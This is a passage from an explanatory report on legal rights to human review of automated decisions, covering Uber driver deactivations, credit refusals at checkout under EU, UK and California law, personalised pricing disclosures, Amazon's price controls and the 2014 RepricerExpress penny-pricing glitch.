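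Courts have also not settled which decisions are significant enough for Article 22. WIE International, a foundation that has brought a collective action against Uber in the Netherlands, argues that the software's decisions on drivers' pay and on who gets each trip breach the article too. Each of these decisions involves much less money than a lost account, but a driver may face dozens a day. Uber could hardly have a person review every trip, so if the claim succeeds, it would probably have to rely on one of the article's exceptions.

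### A fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The investigation followed a complaint that a French human rights organisation made on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The regulator found decisions with no review at all, whereas the court had considered a review that Uber could not prove was real. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by the French data protection regulator, lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. It does not list permanent deactivations for fraud, which the Kraków team was supposed to review.

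Uber has said it will appeal. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports Uber's position that it never automated permanent deactivations and that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. DutchNews.nl (2026), however, reports Uber's position as being that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. This implies that it once did, though the reporters' paraphrasing may explain the difference.

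Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one of several years and leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, overstates the amount. The regulator has not published a total, so outsiders can't judge how far the fine is out of proportion to the harm. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

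The finding on temporary blocks may matter most to marketplaces, many of which would like software to freeze a suspicious account at once and have a person review it a few days later. The regulator holds that even a temporary block can affect a driver significantly, because it stops all income from the platform. The same argument applies to a sole trader who loses a weekend's sales before Christmas. A marketplace would have to show that an exception covered the freeze, even though it could argue that a fraudster can do a lot of damage in a weekend. Uber's appeal may clarify how short a block must be for its effect not to count as significant.

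### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since adopted stricter rules for people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers an estimated 43 million workers in areas such as ride-hailing, delivery, cleaning and translation. It may cover the courier who delivers a shopper's order, but it doesn't cover the sole trader who sold the order, because she isn't selling her labour.

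Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent, and the worker doesn't have to prove the effect was significant. Punto Informatico's *Gig economy* notes that workers can also ask for an explanation and for human review of a decision that infringes their rights. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks.

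The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the software and to give them the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms must not dismiss or punish them for doing this job. Chinese refund staff told Zhang and colleagues that they lost their bonus if they responded too slowly, a problem this kind of protection could help with. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, which could reveal faults that no single complaint would.

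Read literally, these rules prevent software from suspending a driver even when a passenger reports an assault, so a platform needs someone on duty at all hours who can act on such reports. The rules also can't guarantee careful decisions, because a platform could put someone like Tom in charge of suspensions and say that a human had made each one. The directive requires training and authority, which makes this harder to defend, but it sets no minimum time per case, and a court would probably have to ask for the kind of evidence that Uber lacked.

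Workers can use most of these rights only after their country has written them into national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and most countries missed it. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, cites an EUobserver count in which only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the directive in time. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of it. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status, which is the directive's other main subject.

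In late November, Human Rights Watch counted only three countries that had implemented the Platform Work Directive, not including Lithuania, and eight that had not published a draft law (*EU*, 2026). Germany was one of the eight, and its labour ministry confirmed on the day of the deadline that it was still working on the law (dpa-AFX, *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer*, 2026). France was also still drafting its law, while Poland had published a draft in August. In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, Szabová (2026) expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027.

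The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the rules, as employers' groups have asked. If an app closes a Berlin driver's account in the meantime, he generally can't sue the company under the directive itself, but he can still rely on Article 22 because the GDPR applies directly in every member state.

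### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite it as part of the Digital Omnibus, which would also repeal the platform-to-business regulation. The new version would list the three current exceptions as the conditions under which a company may make automated decisions, instead of describing a right not to be subject to them.

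The biggest practical change concerns contracts. At present, someone can argue that an automated decision was not "necessary" for a contract because a person could have made it. The Commission's text would rule out this argument. A marketplace could then argue more easily that it needs automatic suspensions to perform its contracts with sellers, and would no longer have to explain why Ines couldn't have looked at the account first.

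PPC Land comments that this text would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. That is probably true of the missing human review, but Uber would still have had to show that the deactivations were necessary for its contracts with drivers. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions, and the change to the contract exception would not have excused that.

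The person affected could still obtain human intervention and contest the decision, so it would matter whether a reviewer had the authority, information and time to change it. But the review would more often come after the suspension, and only if the person asked for it. In a survey the Dutch regulator published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

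The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to the change before it can take effect, and the current Article 22 applies until then. PPC Land described the text as still unsettled in August 2026. If the Commission's version passes, a courier in a country that has implemented the Platform Work Directive will still have the right to have a person decide before an app suspends the account. A sole trader on a marketplace may have to wait until after the suspension to ask for a human decision.

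## Credit refused at checkout: human review in the EU, the UK and California

When a shopper asks to pay in instalments, the lender's software usually answers within seconds, too fast for a person to take part. Suppose Nadia wants to buy a €240 vacuum cleaner in three payments of €80. The lender refuses because a credit agency's file on her lists an unpaid phone bill that belongs to another woman with the same name. EU rules that apply from 20 November 2026 let Nadia ask for a person to review the refusal. A UK lender must provide human intervention if the refusal affects her significantly and nobody was meaningfully involved in it. California's rules also mention lending, but state law exempts much of the data that lenders use.

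Lenders have good reason to bring in a person only after a refusal, because checking every refusal in advance would be expensive. If a lender receives a million applications a month and refuses 150,000, spending five minutes checking each refusal would take about 83 reviewers, each working 150 hours a month. If the lender waits for complaints and 2% of refused applicants complain, two reviewers are enough.

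### When the score is the decision

The shop, the lender and the credit agency may all have a part in the decision to refuse Nadia credit. The shop can't overrule the lender. The lender can blame the credit score, and the agency can reply that it doesn't lend money.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. After a lender refused OQ a loan, OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the credit score it had calculated. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that the lenders who bought its scores made the decisions.

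The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on the German court's account that a low SCHUFA score led lenders to refuse credit in almost all cases.

The court didn't say how strong the link has to be. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score clearly draws strongly on it, but one that refuses 60 and accepts the other 40 after reading their bank statements probably doesn't. If a lender fed the score into its own software, together with the shopper's payment history and the price of the item, that software would make the decision, and Nadia could turn to the lender under the same article.

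She may have to contact both companies anyway. The lender may not know which record lowered the score, and the agency can delete the wrong phone bill but can't grant the loan.

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a ruling of 27 February 2025, describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), the contract would have cost her €10 a month. The case suggests that a refusal can matter legally even when little money is involved, though the court didn't set a minimum amount.

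The court ruled that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The agency has to explain which personal data it used and how, so handing over a formula isn't enough. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result may be enough. For Nadia, the most useful explanation would be that the lender would have accepted her without the phone bill. A list of 200 weighted variables would be more complete but probably wouldn't help her find the mistake.

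Agencies object that explanations reveal trade secrets, as Uber did in the Amsterdam case. Under the ruling, an agency that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

### The EU's new right to a review

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), a new consumer credit law, directly regulates credit refusals at checkout. Member states had to adopt national versions by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

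The directive covers pay-later loans that the previous one left out, including interest-free loans and loans under €200. Member states can exempt these small loans from some advertising and information rules, but not from the right to a review.

Some shops also let customers pay later without involving a lender. If a small shop sends Nadia an interest-free invoice due within 30 days of delivery, the directive doesn't apply, because it exempts such deferrals for up to 50 days. The limit for large online sellers is 14 days, so the directive would cover the same invoice from one of them. The exemption doesn't apply if a separate lender offers the credit, however short the term.

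Under Article 18 of the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, Nadia can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. When the lender refuses her, it must tell her without delay that it used automated processing, that she has a right to "human assessment", and how she can contest the decision. If the refusal is based on a credit database, the lender must also give her the search result, details of the database and the categories of data it considered, which should lead her to the phone bill.

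Article 18 applies whenever the assessment of Nadia's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. This is much broader than Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on such processing. A lender can't avoid the review by having an employee approve each refusal, so Nadia doesn't have to prove that the employee's approval was meaningless. She also doesn't have to show that being unable to pay for a vacuum cleaner in instalments affected her significantly.

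The right has a gap for fraud checks. If the software refused Nadia because it suspected her of using a stolen identity, the lender could argue that it had never assessed her creditworthiness. She might see the same message whether the refusal was over fraud or credit, and wouldn't know which right she had until the lender explained it.

The lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, so a reviewer can't simply overrule the software's refusal. If Nadia proves that the phone bill isn't hers, the reviewer can repeat the assessment with the right data and approve the loan, but he has to refuse if her income is too low. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its aims, a review need not lead to credit, and a good assessment doesn't oblige the lender to lend.

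Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify how much authority the reviewer needs or what evidence the reviewer has to read. If the lender earns 3% on the purchase, or €7.20, that covers less than 15 minutes of work by a reviewer who costs €30 an hour. A quick second look at the same score would be cheaper, but the reviewer would repeat the mistake about the phone bill. Even a careful review may come too late if the vacuum cleaner was on sale for only one weekend.

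### Oversight under the AI Act, postponed

The AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The lender must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

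These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Unlike the proposed change to Article 22, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus has already become law, as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July.

Systems already in use before the new date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. A lender could therefore introduce a scoring system in November 2027 and run it for years without Article 14 oversight. Lenders often retrain their software on data from new customers, so there may be disputes about whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

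Article 14 would not give Nadia a review in any case, because it doesn't require a person to read each application. A lender might comply with a small team that watches refusal rates and can switch the system off. That team could notice that refusals had doubled overnight after a faulty update, but it would probably miss one phone bill in the wrong file. The consumer credit directive is better suited to correcting that kind of mistake.

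### Britain permits the decision and requires safeguards

Until February 2026, UK law had its own version of Article 22, with the same exceptions for contracts, legal authority and consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox writes that the new articles took effect on 5 February and don't apply retroactively. She describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

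A British lender can now let software refuse Nadia without showing that automating the decision was necessary for a contract. Tighter limits remain for especially sensitive data, such as health information. A lender that studies what shoppers buy should therefore be careful, because orders from an online pharmacy may reveal an illness. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its evidence to Parliament on the bill that where no such data was involved, people would lose the right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

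Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act doesn't specify what authority, information or time a reviewer needs. Ministers can decide by regulation whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement. They could exclude review by someone like Tom, who sees only a score and a photograph, or declare that his clicks are enough.

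Nadia's refusal is solely automated because no person can take part in a decision made within seconds. She still has to show that it was significant, and the lender may reply that she could have paid by card. Someone with no savings who needs a fridge would have a stronger case than someone who wants a second pair of trainers. Ministers can decide by regulation what counts as a similarly significant effect.

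If the refusal is significant, Part 5 of the Act requires the lender to have safeguards that let the shopper get information about the decision, make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22C does not repeat the word "meaningful" when it describes this intervention, so a lender might claim that an employee who reads out the score has intervened. That would make the right to contest the decision almost worthless. The Public Law Project had warned that the bill might miss an opportunity to clarify these safeguards.

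Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, could settle some of this in its guidance. It published a draft on 31 March 2026, and the law firm Stevens & Bolton describes the draft as a response to the Act and the rapid spread of AI systems. A lender could ignore an example in the guidance more easily than a condition in a statute, but the example would still help a shopper argue that reading out the score is not a review.

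### California's three conditions

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) has written rules on automated decision-making technology. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision.

Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* lists three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse that output alongside other information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If a reviewer meets all three, the decision falls outside the rules. In its reply to public comments, the CPPA confirmed that the requirements for notices, opt-outs and access apply only to technology that makes significant decisions "without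 human involvement".

These conditions are more specific than the British definition and cover the authority, competence and information discussed in the Uber case, but they don't set a minimum time. Tom would not meet them because he needs a supervisor's approval to reject a closure. If his employer gave him full authority and the complete file but only 72 seconds per case, a court would have to decide whether anyone can analyse a file that quickly.

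A lender that leaves the decision to software must notify Nadia before using it. The notice must explain in plain language how the software works and how the lender uses its output. By default, Nadia can then opt out and ask for a different process. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* gives a purely human review as an example.

The lender can offer Nadia an appeal instead of the opt-out. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* explains that the appeal must go to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Lenders will probably prefer to offer appeals. If 1% of a million monthly applicants opted out, people would have to decide 10,000 applications a month, whereas if 2% of the 150,000 refused applicants appealed, they would have to review only 3,000. An appeal may also suit Nadia,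 since she gets an instant answer and needs a person only if the software refuses her, but she can't keep the software out of the decision.

The rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, which include instalment plans. They also cover decisions about jobs and healthcare, and National Law Review lists housing and education among the significant decisions. Most other decisions on a shopping platform aren't covered, so a shopper can't use the rules to contest a product's rank in search results, a rejected refund or a block on reading reviews. The rules probably don't help a trader whose seller account Amazon suspends, because selling goods isn't on the list.

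Even a credit refusal may fall outside California's rules. The state's privacy act exempts personal information that companies collect or use subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy. A lender will usually hold Nadia's application under that federal law, so she may be unable to demand an appeal under the state rules. A shop that uses its own records of her purchases to decide whether to offer instalments might find it harder to claim the exemption. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, another federal law, entitles refused applicants to specific reasons for the refusal but not to human review.

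### Reaching a person who can't change the answer

Nadia may have to deal with a chatbot before reaching a person. The EU's rules on financial services sold at a distance, which apply from 19 June 2026 according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023), give consumers a right to human intervention when a trader uses online tools such as chatbots. According to a European Parliament summary, this is meant to help consumers understand how a contract would affect their finances.

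This would help a shopper who doesn't understand what happens if she misses the second payment. It would help Nadia much less, because the lender has refused her a contract and she needs somebody to correct the assessment. The right may not even apply to the loan she applied for. Arthur Cox's *Distance marketing reforms finalised* notes that EU laws for particular financial services prevail where they have their own rules on explanations, and the consumer credit directive has such rules.

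Spain goes further in its customer service law, BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025), which entered into force on 28 December 2025. Companies must let customers deal with a human on request, as KPMG (2026) explains, and the law also covers companies established outside Spain. According to Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, the law covers basic services, including financial services, and large companies in other sectors. The thresholds for large companies include at least 250 employees and annual turnover above €50 million.

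Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt. Monlex, a law firm, advises them to design phone menus and chatbots so that customers can switch to a person at any point from the start, and to measure whether they meet a standard of 95% within three minutes.

The position is more complicated for lenders because customer-service rules for a particular sector take priority over the new general law, as Confianza Online's *Guía sobre la Ley de Servicios a la Clientela* explains. Palá Laguna's *Los servicios de atención al cliente de las entidades financieras* (2026) reports that the law also changed the rules for financial institutions and set out a procedure for customers' complaints.

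A company could meet the three-minute standard and still give Nadia no chance of an override. Suppose an agent in Madrid answers her call after 40 seconds, sees the word "refused" on the screen and can't access the score. Like the Amazon forum moderator, he can sympathise but can't change the outcome. Hiring more agents like him would shorten the queue without reversing any wrong refusals.

A support agent who can't reassess a shopper refused credit can still help her. He can tell her that she has a right to a review, accept a document that the chatbot couldn't read, and send her file to a colleague who can reassess her. If he can do none of these things, a good chatbot that links to the review form may help her more.

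### Evidence that a review works

A lender can check its reviewers' approvals against whether the borrowers later repaid, which few marketplaces can do. Suppose reviewers approve 600 of the 3,000 applicants who ask for a review each month. If 4% of those 600 fail to repay, compared with 3% of the borrowers the software accepted, the reviewers have found 576 borrowers who repaid after the software had refused them. That would be good evidence that the reviews are real and fairly accurate.

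It would not show how many of the other 149,400 refused applicants would have repaid. Lending to a random sample of them would test this directly, but the consumer credit directive forbids lending to people whose assessments indicate they are unlikely to repay as agreed. A European lender could instead have experienced staff recheck a random sample of refused files against recent bank statements.

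None of the laws discussed here expressly requires a lender to run this test or to record how long a reviewer spent on a case. The consumer credit directive comes closest to requiring useful evidence, because the lender must document its assessment procedures and keep the information it used on income, expenses and other circumstances. If Nadia's file still contains only the wrong phone bill after her review, she has a good argument that nobody considered her evidence.

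| Rule | What triggers it | Who may use it | What the reviewer must be able to do | What evidence the firm must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | A significant decision by software alone, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Any individual | Consider the relevant data and change the outcome, according to regulators' guidance | Enough to demonstrate compliance, with no set record of each review |
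| Directive 2023/2225 | Automated processing in a creditworthiness assessment | Consumers seeking credit that the directive covers | Explain the assessment, hear the consumer and review the decision | Assessment procedures and the financial information used |
| AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Use of an AI system to assess creditworthiness | No individual right to a review under Article 14 | Understand the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system | Logs that the system generates |
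| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Any individual | Intervene when asked, though the Act doesn't say with what powers | Enough to demonstrate compliance, with no set record of each review |
| California's rules | A significant decision without human involvement, unless the data is exempt | California residents | Overturn the decision, if the firm offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | A risk assessment that covers the data and the system's logic |
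| Directive 2023/2673 | Use of a chatbot or similar tool to explain a financial contract | Consumers, unless a law for that service prevails | Explain the contract's effects | No set record of the conversation |
| Spain's Ley 10/2025 | A customer's request for a person | Customers of the companies it covers | Deal with the customer, with no power to override a credit decision | Measurements of service quality, such as waiting times |

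## Prices and rankings: disclosure and opt-outs in place of human review

A person who browses a marketplace for ten minutes may see several hundred prices and search positions that software set. Almost none of these decisions carries a right to human review. Paying €3 more for a water bottle will rarely affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. Lawmakers have instead required companies to disclose some of these decisions and to let people switch off some of the personalisation. This may be enough for shoppers, but a seller can lose most of its income when its products drop in the search results, even if they stay listed.

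### The notice beside the price

Since May 2022, EU consumer law has required online traders to tell shoppers before they buy if the price "was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". The rule covers a price based on a shopper's browsing history, for example. It does not cover dynamic pricing, in which the price changes for everybody with demand, unless the trader also personalises it. The trader does not have to reveal which data it used or what other people pay.

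Suppose a shop offers Nadia a vacuum cleaner for €240 and her neighbour the same one for €215. The notice would alert Nadia that a lower price might exist, but she couldn't demand that a person reconsider hers. She would have to find the lower price herself, perhaps by opening the page in a private browser window or asking the neighbour. EU law also gives her 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, so if she finds the lower price a week later, she can return the vacuum cleaner and order it again, though she may have to pay for the return.

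New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. A business that uses a shopper's personal data to set a price algorithmically must display a fixed sentence, which Regulatory Oversight's *New York Begins Enforcing Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act* (2025) reprints: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." According to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026), personal data includes anything a business could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. A price based on the shopper's phone may therefore need the notice even if the shop doesn't know who owns the phone. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* (2026) lists several exceptions, including financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and some lower prices that companies offer existing subscribers.

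The New York notice doesn't tell shoppers what the price would be without their personal data either. ConsumerAffairs' *Algorithmic pricing law takes effect in New York* advises shoppers to compare prices with other people, watch for "exclusive" discounts and note whether a price changes after they search for similar items. A shopper who suspects that a business has left out the notice can complain to the state's attorney general, but can't sue under the act. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Imposes New Disclosure Requirements on Businesses* (2026) says that the attorney general first sends a cease-and-desist letter with a deadline for fixing the violation. A business that misses the deadline faces an injunction or a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

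A shop could therefore omit the notice, wait for a letter, add the notice in time and pay no penalty under the act. Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* points out that the attorney general doesn't have to prove that any consumer suffered harm. But even a successful case only makes the shop display the notice, and the shop can go on charging the same price.

A business may be safest putting the notice on everything it sells. But a shopper who sees it beside all 60 items in a grocery basket can't tell which prices are discounts and which are surcharges, and will probably stop reading it. In January 2026 the attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to the grocery delivery platform Instacart about reports that shoppers saw different prices for identical products from the same stores. LexBlog reports that her letter also questioned whether Instacart's disclosures were "clear and conspicuous".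 The letter didn't establish a violation.

James has since backed two bills that go further. Together they would ban personalised algorithmic pricing based on consumer data and let shoppers sue, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Algorithmic and Surveillance Based Pricing in State AGs Crosshairs* (2026). Shoppers would no longer have to search for the better price, but they might also lose personal discounts, depending on the exceptions.

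### How Amazon demotes an expensive offer

Sellers on Amazon set their own prices, but Amazon's software checks them. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon places one offer, which it calls the Featured Offer, next to the "Add to cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. This space is widely known as the Buy Box, and shoppers have to look further down the page for the other offers. According to PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third party seller prices on marketplace*, the Buy Box produces the vast majority of transactions on Amazon's German store, so an offer outside it can stay on sale but lose most of its buyers.

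Bundeskartellamt (2025), a preliminary assessment by Germany's competition authority, describes how Amazon's algorithms and statistical models calculate frequently changing price caps from current and earlier prices on Amazon and prices in other online shops. If an offer exceeds its cap, Amazon may remove it or keep it out of the Buy Box. If Amazon keeps an offer out of the Buy Box, it may also show the offer less prominently in search results and exclude it from advertising. If every seller of a product exceeds the cap, the product may have no Buy Box.

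In Amazon's *How pricing mechanisms help customers find great deals and benefit selling partners*, the company defends the checks with four examples.

| What the check looks for | Amazon's example | What Amazon does |
|---|---|---|
| A pricing error | A phone worth €899 listed for €8.99 | Pauses the listing and asks the seller to verify the price |
| Abusive pricing | A €30 fan listed for €150 during a heat wave | Removes the offer temporarily |
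| An unusually high price | A €150 backpack listed for €225 | Will probably not feature the offer |
| A lower price elsewhere | A television listed for €750 that other shops sell for €700 | Does not feature the offer |

Linklaters' *Amazon’s price control scheme prohibited*, a law firm's summary of the German case, describes the "pricing error" category as offers priced well above Amazon's cap. Few sellers would object to the first check as Amazon describes it, but a seller who deliberately charges a high price hasn't made an error and may not want the check applied.

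The television is the hardest example to defend, because the seller may be unable to match the other shop's price. Suppose the steel-bottle company spends €20 to make and ship each bottle, and Amazon takes a 15% commission. At a price of €30, the company earns €5.50 per bottle. If another shop sells the bottle for €23, matching that price means losing €0.45 on every sale. The company could sell 100 bottles a week at a loss, or keep its price at €30, lose the Buy Box and perhaps sell 20 at a profit. It will keep the higher price if it can survive on the €110 a week those sales would earn.

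Amazon argues that shoppers would lose trust in its store if it featured offers they could beat elsewhere. It also says that the vast majority of customers who compare all the offers choose the featured one. This is some evidence that Amazon chooses well, but the offer's prominent position and the button beside it may also influence shoppers. Amazon could separate the two effects by showing a random group of shoppers a different featured offer.

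### What the German authority decided

On 5 February 2026 the Bundeskartellamt banned Amazon's existing price controls on its German marketplace. Amazon may now use such controls only in exceptional cases, particularly price gouging, and must follow the authority's specifications. The authority acted mainly because Amazon both runs a store that accounts for about 60% of online retail sales of goods in Germany and competes there with the sellers whose prices it checks. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said that influencing competitors' prices is permissible only in "the most exceptional cases" (English version quoted in Ahrens, 2026, *German Competition Authority Deploys Novel "Profit Skimming" Power For The First Time*).

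The authority also worried about the effect on shops outside Amazon. If another shop cuts the price of the bottle to €23 and Amazon's sellers immediately match it, the shop wins few new customers and has less reason to cut prices again. Shoppers might then pay more everywhere, even though each check pushes a price down. The authority suggested that Amazon could encourage low prices by reducing its fees. With a commission of 10%, the bottle company would break even at €22.22 instead of €23.53 and could match the other shop's price without a loss.

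Amazon had been notifying sellers who exceeded a cap and asking them to adjust their prices. When it found a lower price elsewhere, it also suggested a competitive price. But in its press release, *Bundeskartellamt untersagt Amazon die Anwendung von sogenannten Preiskontrollmechanismen*, the authority criticises both the rules and the notifications as unclear. Sellers could not tell how Amazon set the caps or roughly where they lay, so they could not predict when an offer would disappear from view.

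Where Amazon may still control prices, it must send a notice about the specific case. According to Linklaters, the notice covers the affected product, the duration of the control, the price that triggered it and the threshold behind it. Amazon's terms must also explain how the mechanism works, how often the caps change and what sanctions apply. Amazon may not reduce an offer's visibility in the Buy Box based on price alone, and must also consider factors such as stock and delivery speed.

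Such a notice would help the bottle company find a mistake. If the threshold is €15, the software may have compared the company's one-litre bottle with a half-litre version. But Linklaters does not list a human reviewer among the requirements, so the company may have no one to appeal to.

The Digital Services Act might fill this gap. It requires platforms to give reasons when they demote or remove a listing for breaking their terms, and Amazon bases its price checks on a published policy. A seller that loses the Buy Box over its price could therefore argue that it is entitled to a complaint process under human supervision. Amazon could reply that it only featured a better offer. A seller whose bottle ranks 40th because the software predicts that shoppers will prefer 39 others would have a much weaker claim, since nobody has accused that seller of breaking a rule.

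The authority also ordered Amazon to give up about €59 million of the economic benefit from its conduct, as a first instalment because the violation was continuing. This is not a fine, but the money goes to the state, so a seller who lost sales would have to claim damages separately. The decision isn't final, and the Federal Court of Justice has scheduled a hearing for 26 January 2027, according to *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon* (Schebitz, 2026).

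### Goods for a penny

Sellers can also lose control of their own pricing software. In 2014, many sellers on Amazon's UK store used RepricerExpress, a Derry company's program that automatically adjusted their prices to keep them competitive. Between 7pm and 8pm on 12 December, it cut the prices of thousands of items to as little as 1p.

Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, found out when a competitor phoned him. By the end of the hour he had 1,600 orders, some for 100 copies of an item. He took his shop offline, but Amazon had already marked orders worth more than £30,000 as dispatched and could not cancel them. Judith Blackford, who sold fancy dress costumes, phoned Amazon, but the support line was closed until morning. The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas* also describes a phone seller whose order went out 24 hours after he had asked Amazon to stop it. He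 told the paper that "it's very hard to put a human being into the process" once the computer has started.

The games retailer Go2Games shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for £146.59, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Most other losses reported that weekend were estimates. Amazon cancelled the vast majority of the orders without charging fees, and told sellers whose goods had gone out to ask the software company about compensation. The cancellations lowered sellers' ratings, but RepricerExpress said Amazon had assured it that sellers' accounts would not suffer.

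Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes the glitch to a self-reinforcing loop in which the program kept lowering prices. This is plausible, since programs that undercut each other can behave this way, but Fortune doesn't cite a source. On the same day, Channel 4 News reported that the cause was still unclear, and RepricerExpress had told its clients over the weekend that it was investigating.

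### Floors, ceilings and pause switches

When a program reprices thousands of items an hour, a person can't approve every change, and most will take effect unreviewed even if staff are allowed to override them. The seller can still set a limit in advance by choosing a floor, the lowest price the program may charge. To avoid selling at a loss, the bottle company needs a floor that covers its €20 cost after the 15% commission, which is 20 divided by 0.85, or €23.53. If two programs kept undercutting each other by 1%, starting from €30, they would reach this floor after about 25 cuts, and the company's program would stop there even if its rival kept cutting.

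Automated prices can also rise uncontrollably. Suppose one seller's program always charges 1% less than its only rival, whose program always charges 25% more than the first seller. Each round raises both prices by about 24%, and after ten rounds a €30 bottle costs about €250. A ceiling of €40 would prevent this. During a heat wave, it would also keep the company from charging a price it later regretted.

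These bounds have to be enforced outside the repricing program, since a bug may make the program ignore a floor it stores itself. The marketplace should therefore check the price again before publishing it. Amazon's check for pricing errors works roughly this way. If a phone's price drops to €8.99, Amazon takes it off sale until the seller verifies the price. The seller then has the role that Baum and Laux call a gate, but only for the rare price that looks wrong. If a check like this had stopped the penny listings in 2014, the sellers would have lost an evening's sales but kept their stock.

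Bounds can also hinder good decisions. A company that wants to clear last year's bottles for €18 has to lower its floor first. This takes a minute and forces somebody to decide that the loss is worth it, but a company with 20,000 products may be tempted to set every floor at zero.

A pause switch covers faults that nobody expected when setting the bounds, but it helps only if somebody notices the fault in time. Le Corre's shop was receiving about 27 orders a minute, so nearly 270 more would have arrived if an alarm had taken ten minutes to reach him. Software can pause itself faster than a person can, for instance when more than 5% of a shop's prices change by over 30% within a few minutes.

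Stopping the program also doesn't correct the prices it has already published. RepricerExpress was still replacing wrong prices at 11.08pm, about three hours after the faulty hour ended, and mostly finished early on Saturday. A useful emergency switch would therefore restore the last good prices and hold any orders taken since. Richard Lloyd of the consumer group Which? said that shops don't usually have to honour an obvious pricing mistake, and that under some shops' terms there is no contract until the goods leave the warehouse. Delaying dispatch by an hour might have saved Le Corre more than a perfect support line would have.

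### Switching off a personal ranking

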